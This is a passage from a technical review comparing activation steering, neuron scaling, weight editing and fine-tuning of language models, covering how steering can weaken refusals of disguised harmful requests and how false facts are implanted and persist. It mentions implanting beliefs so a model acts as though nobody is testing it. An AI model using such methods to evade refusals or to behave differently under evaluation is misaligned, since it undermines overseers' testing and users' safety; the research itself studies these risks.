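A made-up example shows how steering can make a model answer disguised harmful requests while it still refuses plainly harmful ones. Suppose a model answers any request that scores above 0. A harmless request that sounds dangerous and a disguised harmful request both score −1, and a plainly harmful request scores −5. Steering adds 2 to every score. The first two requests now score 1, so the model answers the harmless one, as intended, but also the disguised one. The plainly harmful request scores −3, so the model still refuses it.

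If a general increase in willingness to answer were the whole explanation, fine-tuning against over-refusal should weaken a model in much the same way. Goyal and Daumé did not include a fine-tuned model, so their results don't show that the problem is specific to steering. However, one result doesn't fit the explanation. The vector trained on example answers made Llama-3.1-8B answer fewer harmless requests in the second set (22%, down from 43%), yet safe answers to disguised requests still fell by 19 points.

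The problem extends beyond refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models could still answer questions without a text, but they answered wrongly more often when the text was irrelevant or misleading. Adding hard cases such as disguised requests to the examples might help, though Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new kinds of attack.

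### Vectors that have nothing to do with safety

Even a vector with no intended meaning can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several models in random directions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The rate averaged 17% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B across 100 harmful requests and 1,000 random vectors. The study counted incoherent answers as safe, so they don't explain the increase.

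Korznikov and colleagues also steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many, often interpretable features. On a single test request, these directions raised the rate by 2 to 4 points more than random ones did. The most harmful directions represented benign concepts, so a reassuring label is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

These vectors were large, often longer than the activations themselves. Raj tested steering at strengths chosen to preserve general ability. On average, CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length left it nearly unchanged. The two findings are compatible if random vectors do harm mainly when they are large. But Raj's test used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors, which are quite different from requests for harmful help.

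When a steering vector is built to produce a particular behavior, its effect on safety depends heavily on its direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering could raise attack success by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the target behavior. It attributes this to overlap between the vectors and the directions that represent refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* isolates the part of a vector that weakens safety. Removing that part restored safety and kept most of the intended effect, which is evidence that steering doesn't have to weaken safety.

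### How one safety behavior moves others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across 17 datasets in seven areas, including bias, hallucination, social behavior and reasoning. They applied five steering methods to three models, with one target at a time, and measured what they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

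The average covers every dataset outside the target area. If three scores change by 6, −8 and 0 points, entanglement is √(100/3), or about 5.8, although their plain average is about −0.7. Squaring keeps gains and losses from canceling out, so even an unplanned improvement counts as a side effect.

Steering barely changed reasoning, with average entanglement below 2% whatever the target. It had the largest effect on social behaviors, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgments, so reasoning tests alone would miss most of the side effects. Entanglement for these behaviors and judgments exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behavior deteriorated by 76%.

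The direction of the changes was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Steering toward compliance with harmful requests made Llama-3.1-8B much more biased but had a negligible effect on bias in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the five methods made hallucination slightly worse while also changing other behavior.

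Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering vector that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering reversed much of this increase and was usually at least as effective on the target. It worked poorly against bias, probably because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts, so steering was applied too often.

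### Steering within a budget

A filter of this kind limits side effects in advance. Raj took the idea further by setting explicit limits, letting CAA lower a model's accuracy by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Four models, seven behaviors and two steering directions gave 56 cases. In each case, Raj picked the strength that changed the behavior most within the limit, then kept that strength fixed and repeated the measurements on new questions. A setting passed if the behavior still changed as intended and the accuracy losses stayed within the limit.

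| Budget | Cases with any steering | Surviving settings | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates exclude cases in which the best choice was not to steer. At 1 point, that was true of 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the 56 (16%) ended with a usable setting. The settings that failed mostly did so on ability, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior on new questions.

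The 1-point result probably exaggerates the damage. Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget, and with 1,500 questions that interval is wide. Suppose that steering changes 5% of the answers from right to wrong or back, equally often in each direction. Accuracy stays the same, but the interval reaches down to about

−1.96 × √(0.05/1500) = −0.011

or a loss of 1.1 points, so this harmless setting would fail.

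A budget also limits only the side effects it covers. With the 3-point settings, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. This estimate is rough, because each test had 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%, and more with stronger steering. In free-text answers, hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, whether Raj steered toward it or away from it.

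### Why the strength has to match

Fine-tuning also has side effects. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, even fine-tuning on harmless data made models easier to attack. To compare the damage from steering and fine-tuning fairly, we need to apply them at equal strength, as the first section explained, or at least know how the damage grows with strength.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and SFT, on two Gemma 2 models. They measured how well each method brought a given concept into the models' answers, and averaged its side effects across 11 kinds. In methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. No form of activation steering had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. Methods that needed no optimization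 generally had a worse trade-off between intended effect and side effects than trained ones.

The next table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 2B. Gains and losses are on a scale from 0 to 2. Arrows show the change from English prompts to prompts in four other languages, and retention is the share of the overall benefit that remained in those languages.

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
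|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.92 |
| SFT of all weights | 1.17 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Trained steering at all layers (A-PSR) | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 |

In English, the difference of means achieved less than a third of LoRA's gain, but it reduced relevance nearly as much and fluency about nine times as much. The two methods were not matched for strength, which favors the difference of means, since steering harder would probably have done more damage. In other languages, its gain persisted but its side effects more than doubled. The comparison is limited because Yang and colleagues steered at a single layer that they had chosen to suit other methods, and because the SFT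 figures cover 13 concepts instead of 50.

### Scaling neurons compared with LoRA

Training-free changes do better when their design limits side effects. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, multiply the output of every MLP neuron by its own number:

αⱼ = 1 + k·gⱼ/(Fⱼ + λ)

Here gⱼ measures how much turning up neuron j would promote the desired behavior, and Fⱼ measures how much it would disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text. The number k sets the overall strength, and λ prevents extreme changes where Fⱼ is tiny. If k is 0.1 and two neurons both have a g of 2, but F + λ is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, their multipliers are 1.2 and 1.05. The second neuron changes less because it matters more for ordinary text. Computing g and F requires gradients, but the method then applies the multipliers directly to the weights, without any training steps.

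Wu and colleagues compared CANS with LoRA fine-tuning and with simple neuron scaling, which ignores F and multiplies a selected group of neurons by the same number. For Llama 3 8B, they measured attack success on openly harmful requests and average accuracy on MMLU, a reasoning test and an instruction-following test:

| Intervention | Attack success (%) | Average ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.00 | 68.87 |
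| Simple scaling, weakest | 9.00 | 68.45 |
| Simple scaling, second strongest | 2.50 | 62.93 |
| Simple scaling, strongest | 1.25 | 60.31 |
| LoRA | 2.75 | 65.07 |
| CANS | 1.00 | 65.31 |

At its weakest setting, simple scaling lowers ability by 0.4 points, compared with 3.8 for LoRA, but leaves attack success at 9%. At the setting that comes closest to LoRA's attack success, it lowers ability by 5.9 points, more than LoRA does. CANS and LoRA end up close together, while the two kinds of neuron scaling differ by 5 points of ability at nearly the same attack success. In this case, taking ordinary text into account mattered more than whether the method used training.

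To match strengths, Wu and colleagues saved the LoRA model after every three passes through the data, up to 30. They stopped earlier if its ability fell below that of the CANS model or if its unwanted behavior became rarer. The remaining results give the rate of unwanted behavior first and average ability second, both in percent:

| Target and model | Original | LoRA | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Qwen3-4B | 15.50 / 74.48 | 8.00 / 74.12 | 1.75 / 73.37 |
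| Toxic text, Llama 2 7B | 37.33 / 36.48 | 17.83 / 34.64 | 16.50 / 37.89 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.17 / 74.48 | 4.50 / 73.91 | 1.00 / 74.96 |
| False answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.75 / 73.07 | 12.00 / 71.53 | 0.75 / 73.01 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.50 / 74.79 | 28.75 / 73.48 | 29.75 / 74.90 |

CANS did better on both measures in three of the five rows, but the comparisons were only loosely matched. For toxic text in Llama 2, CANS raised ability above the original level, so a LoRA model that kept its original ability would have triggered the stopping rule, and the reported model comes from the first checkpoint. For harmful answers in Qwen3-4B, CANS had the stronger effect, but LoRA lost less ability. A weaker CANS setting gives a closer match, with ability at about 74.05% and attack success at 10%. LoRA still did slightly better on both measures, though the difference in attack success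 was 8 requests out of 400.

The most striking difference is in Llama 3.1's false answers, but some of the drop to 0.75% may come from the model declining to answer more often. The measure counts "I don't know" as truthful, and the examples for CANS included such answers.

Wu and colleagues also applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B three times in a row, first against false answers, then toxicity, then harmful answers. Ability declined less with CANS than with LoRA. However, Wu and colleagues collected new examples from the modified model before each CANS step, but used examples from the original model for every LoRA step.

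The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of gradient training from the effect of protecting ordinary predictions. CANS had that protection and the LoRA runs did not, although developers can fine-tune with a penalty that keeps a model's predictions close to the original ones. The safety test didn't include disguised requests or harmless ones that sound dangerous, so it could not detect the kind of damage that Goyal and Daumé found.

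## Implanting a false fact by editing or by training

Besides changing how a model behaves, researchers can change what it treats as true. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions two uses: getting a model to act as though nobody were testing it, and replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Rank-one edits, which can also strengthen refusal, can implant a fact within seconds. The alternative is to fine-tune the model on text that presents the fact as true. Comparisons of the two methods disagree about which works better, largely because they use different data and tests.

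### How ROME edits one fact

ROME edits an MLP matrix W that acts as a lookup table, mapping a key k that identifies a subject to a value v that carries the model's information about that subject. For the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the edited matrix should map the Space Needle's key to a value that leads to the answer "Paris" and leave the values for other keys unchanged.

To get the key, ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the activations at the name's last token. Gradient descent then finds the value that leads to the new answer. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* explains, the search also keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. The search changes no weights, and ROME then calculates the weight change algebraically from the key and value.

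Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that W maps K to V with the smallest possible squared error, which implies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should also keep this error as small as possible, but under the condition that W′k = v. The standard way to minimize something under a condition is to add a vector of unknowns, Λ, called Lagrange multipliers. Setting the derivative to zero gives

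W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves

(W′ − W) C = Λkᵀ, and therefore W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v now determines Λ, because Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk has to equal v. The complete update is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The column, v − Wk, is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and the row determines how much of that difference to add to the output for each input. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

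For a small example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix is

W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

with a semicolon between its rows. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k and still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to give (0.8, 0.6), now gives (0, 1.4). It overlaps with k, so it receives 80% of the change. If this key belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the model might now misplace that one too.

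The matrix C limits this spillover. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that C⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which many existing keys lie and enlarges those in which few lie, so the edit mostly changes directions that stored facts rarely use.

### Editing many facts with MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once, spreading the edit over several layers. It looks for a change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

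‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ are those of the facts to preserve. The solution is again a single formula:

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT therefore trades accuracy on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to avoid this trade-off by multiplying the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. The preserved keys K₀ then give the same output as before, because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. The method builds P from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, keeping only the directions in which these keys have almost no component (the null space).

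The toy model shows where the disturbance goes. The table gives the share of the change (−1, 1) that each key receives. In the middle row, many stored keys lie along (0.8, 0.6), so that C = I + 9uuᵀ with u = (0.8, 0.6). In the last row, a projection like AlphaEdit's protects that direction completely. (AlphaEdit also penalizes large changes, which this example ignores.)

| Setting | Edited key (1, 0) | Key (0.8, 0.6) | Key (0, 1) |
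|---|---|---|---|
| ROME with C = I | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| ROME with many keys along (0.8, 0.6) | 100% | 19% | −102% |
| Projection protecting (0.8, 0.6) | 100% | 0% | −133% |

Protecting one direction shifts the disturbance to another. The key (0, 1), which the simplest edit left unchanged, now moves further than the edited key does, and in the opposite direction. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for the edit, but the protection still covers only the facts in the sample.

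AlphaEdit's protection is also incomplete for the facts it is meant to preserve, because the directions it treats as empty are only nearly empty. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit's disturbance of preserved knowledge in Llama 3 8B grows with the number of edits and often exceeds what MEMIT causes.

### The same sentence, edited or trained

When both methods receive the same single sentence, editing does better. The researchers who developed ROME tested it on CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine." They compared it with fine-tuning one layer on the statement, with and without a limit on how far each weight could move. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer, how often it did so for reworded prompts, and how often it still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects, in percent:

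| Model | Method | New fact | Reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | Limited fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

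Ordinary fine-tuning generalized the new fact to reworded prompts but also changed answers about other people. Limiting the fine-tuning reduced this damage but also reduced generalization. ROME avoided both problems, though 15 volunteers found its free text somewhat less fluent than that of limited fine-tuning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With damage to unrelated facts held about equal, editing generalized to paraphrases much better than limited fine-tuning did.

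Both methods used the same sentence, but only ROME also used statistics from Wikipedia to protect other facts and added random texts to make the edit work in different contexts. As with CANS in the previous section, ROME's advantage may come more from protecting ordinary behavior than from avoiding gradient descent.

ROME's advantage also disappears when the edits accumulate. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence and measured the same three percentages:

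| Method | New facts | Reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Fine-tuning now beats ROME and MEMIT on the new facts, and AlphaEdit is the only editing method that still does well. Even AlphaEdit lowered the model's score on similar subjects by more than 20 points.

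### How deeply a fact takes hold

Rewording a sentence is an easy test of whether a model believes an implanted fact. Someone who thought that cakes bake at 450°F would also set an oven to that temperature and defend the figure in an argument. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text. "Belief" here refers to the model's behavior and activations, and does not imply any experience.

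They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each one they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, and used it in three ways:

- For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- For editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and changed each one with AlphaEdit, for example by replacing 350°F with 450°F.
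- For fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the description, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model with LoRA.

Some tests never stated the fact. A downstream task might be to write code for a smart oven, a question about causal implications might concern safety rules in commercial bakeries, and an estimate might be of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Other tests put the model under pressure. In one, a system prompt told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, it had to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact. There was also a debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns. A judge model decided whether each answer fit the false version or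 the true one.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact but not a coherent whole. Prompting did well on the tasks, implications and estimates, but the model often gave up the false claim when challenged. Fine-tuning usually did well both on these tests and when the model was challenged. Facts implanted by fine-tuning also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the training documents were in English. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning barely reduced agreement with six implanted facts, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

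The researchers also trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted facts as true after both prompting and fine-tuning. Since prompted claims often collapsed under challenge, passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change. In a stricter version, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the probes on statements about all but one of these 40 facts, then tested them on the one left out.

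Plausibility made a large difference to fine-tuning:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Behavior after fine-tuning | Missed by the strict probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly robust | All |
| Event before that date | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly robust | 3 of 5 |
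| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly robust | None |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile | None |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Success with the most recent events is less impressive, because the original model already found many of the claims about them plausible. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in most results.

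Claims learned through training do not always generalize this far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of answers to direct questions, but not the models' behavior on downstream tasks or loosely related questions.

### Single sentences or varied documents

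AlphaEdit and fine-tuning started from the same description, but AlphaEdit received a list of short claims while fine-tuning received about 20 million tokens of varied text. The difference in their results could therefore come from the data rather than the method.

One of Slocum's own experiments supports this. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, the documents were only paraphrases of the description. Using more prompts made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on the tests of generalization. Fine-tuning thus loses some of its advantage when its data become repetitive, even though the training method is still gradient descent.

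They also wrote many versions of each claim to give AlphaEdit more data, which did not reliably help. But the extra versions were still short sentences about a subject and an object, so this doesn't test what editing could do with varied documents. AlphaEdit can't readily use such documents because its key is the activation at the last token of the subject, which also reflects everything before it in the sentence. An edit made from a long sentence is therefore tied to that sentence's wording. Short sentences reduce this problem but leave out the context that connects one claim to another. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. The difference in data therefore explains part of the gap, but AlphaEdit's method limits which data it can use.

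The small size of the edits is a less likely explanation. Rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, did much worse than the usual rank 64 after one pass through the documents, but it implanted facts strongly after ten. Its changes are also low-rank, though it can make them in many matrices. Training seems to work better because it fits the change to many different contexts. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on the same short claims that AlphaEdit received.

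Training on that many documents takes a lot of compute and has a side effect that Slocum and colleagues call salience. A model trained to accept false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Asking models about their "surprising beliefs" often revealed the implanted fact. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the problem. So did starting every document with a fixed tag that the model did not have to predict, which taught it to link the topic to the tag.

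### Accepting a fact from the prompt

Prompting looked shallow in Slocum's experiments because the model had not been trained to accept facts from a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Each document began with its fact in a special tag. They then used the same tag to give the model a fact it had never trained on. An answer counted toward the belief rate if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

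For simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. For questions about causal implications and estimates, the belief rate was close to that of models fine-tuned on each fact separately, except when the facts were events after the training data end. Slocum and colleagues found those facts the easiest to implant, but here the model knew nothing about the events and more often attributed them to the prompt.

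Implanting a particular fact deeply may therefore not require changing the weights for that fact. Teaching the model how to treat the tag still took a great deal of gradient descent, and the resulting beliefs were weaker than those from separate fine-tuning when the user pushed back. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new facts, but its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2 because it usually cited the prompt.

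To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong." A false fact in the tag produced about as few of these terms as a true one. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behavior, to discourage the model from citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to mention the source.

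Models fine-tuned on a single false fact also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The shared model, which was trained to use the tag, kept most of this ability.

### What later fine-tuning does to edits

An edit may not last if the model is later trained for another purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in 254 configurations. They edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts in several models, then fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning or general question answering, either with LoRA or DoRA (a variant of LoRA) or by training all the weights.

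Besides the overall success rate, they measured the edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Suppose that 90 of 100 edits work at first, and fine-tuning then breaks 18 of them but makes 5 of the failed ones work. The flip ratio is 18/90, or 20%, but the success rate falls by only 13 points, from 90% to 77%, because the 5 newly working edits offset some of the losses.

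The next table shows success rates after 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions, before and after training on commonsense reasoning:

| Model | Editing method | Before | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
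| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

Training all the weights lowered the score for AlphaEdit's edits in Llama 2 from 93.23% to 24.36%, a larger fall than the drop to 50.45% that Cheng and colleagues call the largest. MEND's edits were not durable either, although MEND computes the weight change with a network trained by gradient descent. Its score fell by 18 or 19 points in each model after 1,000 edits and DoRA fine-tuning.

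The highest reported flip ratio is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. This is hard to reconcile with the success rate in the same setting, which fell from 89.81% to 49.97%. If both measures counted each edit as either a success or a failure, at least 44% of the edits that succeeded before LoRA must have failed after it. In another setting, the success rate fell by 66 percentage points even though the reported flip ratio was zero. It is therefore safer to rely on the success rates.

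Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to remove than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama 2, for instance, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 points and MEMIT's by only 10. But AlphaEdit often started with a higher success rate, and its rate after LoRA was at least as high as MEMIT's in all three models. The clearest evidence for their conclusion comes from GPT-2 XL, where training all the weights destroyed most of AlphaEdit's edits and left MEMIT's intact.

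They suggest that the null space is vulnerable because ordinary text hardly uses it, so fine-tuning can overwrite what is there without raising the loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradient descent barely changes directions that the training inputs don't use, as in the first section's toy model. But LoRA can change them because it starts from random numbers, and so can common optimizers that rescale each weight's step separately. Training may also change earlier layers, so that the subject produces a different key and no longer triggers the edit.

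In GPT-J, however, more than 98% of the edits in the table still worked after fine-tuning of all the weights. With 10,000 edits, this share fell to 89% for MEMIT and 75% for AlphaEdit. Edits to common answers such as "English," "Islam" and "piano" tended to last, while those to rare ones such as "Lecanorales," an order of fungi, tended to disappear. When an edit failed, the original answer often did not come back. One edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia," and after fine-tuning the model answered "London."

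Edits may be fragile partly because they are small. Cheng and colleagues found that editing changed activations mostly from the edited layers onward, while fine-tuning changed them more strongly and across more layers. The direction of the fine-tuning shift was nearly orthogonal to the edit's. Edits that later disappeared had changed activations less than edits that survived.

### Edited, fine-tuned and pretrained facts

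Cheng and colleagues did not test whether facts added by fine-tuning last longer. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared three kinds of facts in GPT-2 XL: false facts added by editing, false facts added by fine-tuning a single layer, and true facts from pretraining. They ran each method until the new fact worked, so every added fact started with a 100% success rate. For further comparison, they included MALMEN, which uses a trained network to compute the edit.

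They then trained the models in four ways: on web text, short factual statements, movie review classification, and instruction following. They removed training texts that shared important words with the facts, to avoid contradicting those facts directly.

About 80% of the pretrained facts remained after the initial edits, and further training hardly changed this. Added facts were less durable. ROME's edits did not last as well as fine-tuned facts after further training on web text, movie reviews or instructions, but they lasted best after training on factual statements. Wen and Zhang suggest that the format matters, because ROME had inserted its facts using similar short statements.

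In one example, ROME edited a model to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" was 0.992 right after the edit, 0.297 after 0.4 passes through the web text and 0.049 after 1.2 passes. "Intel" became the most likely answer, and "Microsoft" did not return to the top three. Pretrained facts started with much lower probabilities, around 0.6 on average, but lasted better. The probability a model assigns to a new fact is therefore a poor sign of how long the fact will last.

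Wen and Zhang attribute the difference to the data. Pretraining presents a fact in many different sentences, while both ROME and their fine-tuning relied on one phrasing and changed a single layer. If this is right, facts implanted by training on Slocum's varied documents should last longer than these edits, but neither durability study included such facts.

Edits sometimes survive fine-tuning better when the edited layer is not trained. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after layer 40 of 48, edits to layer 1 lasted about as well as pretrained facts. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact: 90.6% of the edits still worked after training all layers, compared with 60.3% after training only the unedited layers. The unedited layers included some before the edit, and training those can change the subject's key. Cheng and colleagues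 also note that training fewer layers leads to larger changes in each one.

Pretrained facts are not permanent either. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that continued pretraining on even a small amount of text that contradicts them can reverse them. Wen and Zhang had removed such text, so their results show only that pretrained facts persist through unrelated training.

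## Building a behavior into the weights and then training further

Further training often undoes edits that implant facts. Researchers also edit weights to change behavior, and several methods make a model refuse harmful requests more often. A developer who releases such a model needs to know whether the change will last, but few studies train the edited model further or compare these methods with fine-tuning.

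### Strengthening refusal with a rank-one edit

Rank-one safety injection (ROSI), introduced by Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, starts from a difference of means between activations on harmful and harmless requests, taken from 50 pairs and scaled to length 1. With this safety direction s, the researchers changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

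W′ = W + α·s·w̄ᵀ

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The edited matrix maps an input z to Wz + α(w̄·z)s, so the edit adds a multiple of s proportional to w̄·z, which is the average of the entries of Wz.

This push changes the output even when the output has no component along s, unlike the amplification that Glass and colleagues used for brevity. Suppose s is (1, 0), both methods have a strength of 0.1, and W gives the output (0, 4). Amplification changes nothing because there is no component along s to multiply, while ROSI turns the output into (0.2, 4). But ROSI also turns (0, −4) into (−0.2, −4), which pushes it away from refusal. Because the pushes can go in either direction, only an experiment can show whether together they produce more refusals.

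They did in all nine safety-trained models. These are four of the results, in percent, before and after the edit:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Attack success (WildJailbreak) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100 | 100 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
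| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 45.8 → 45.3 |

MMLU accuracy never changed by more than 0.6 points, though the smallest model lost 4.4 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, so the results provide little evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The edit also worked on "uncensored" models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. To find a usable direction, Abu Shairah and colleagues had to add a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, which they removed for testing. In one 3-billion-parameter model, refusals rose from 50% to 86%. When they computed the direction without the prompt, the edit lowered refusals to 34%, presumably because the difference of means no longer represented refusal.

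### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

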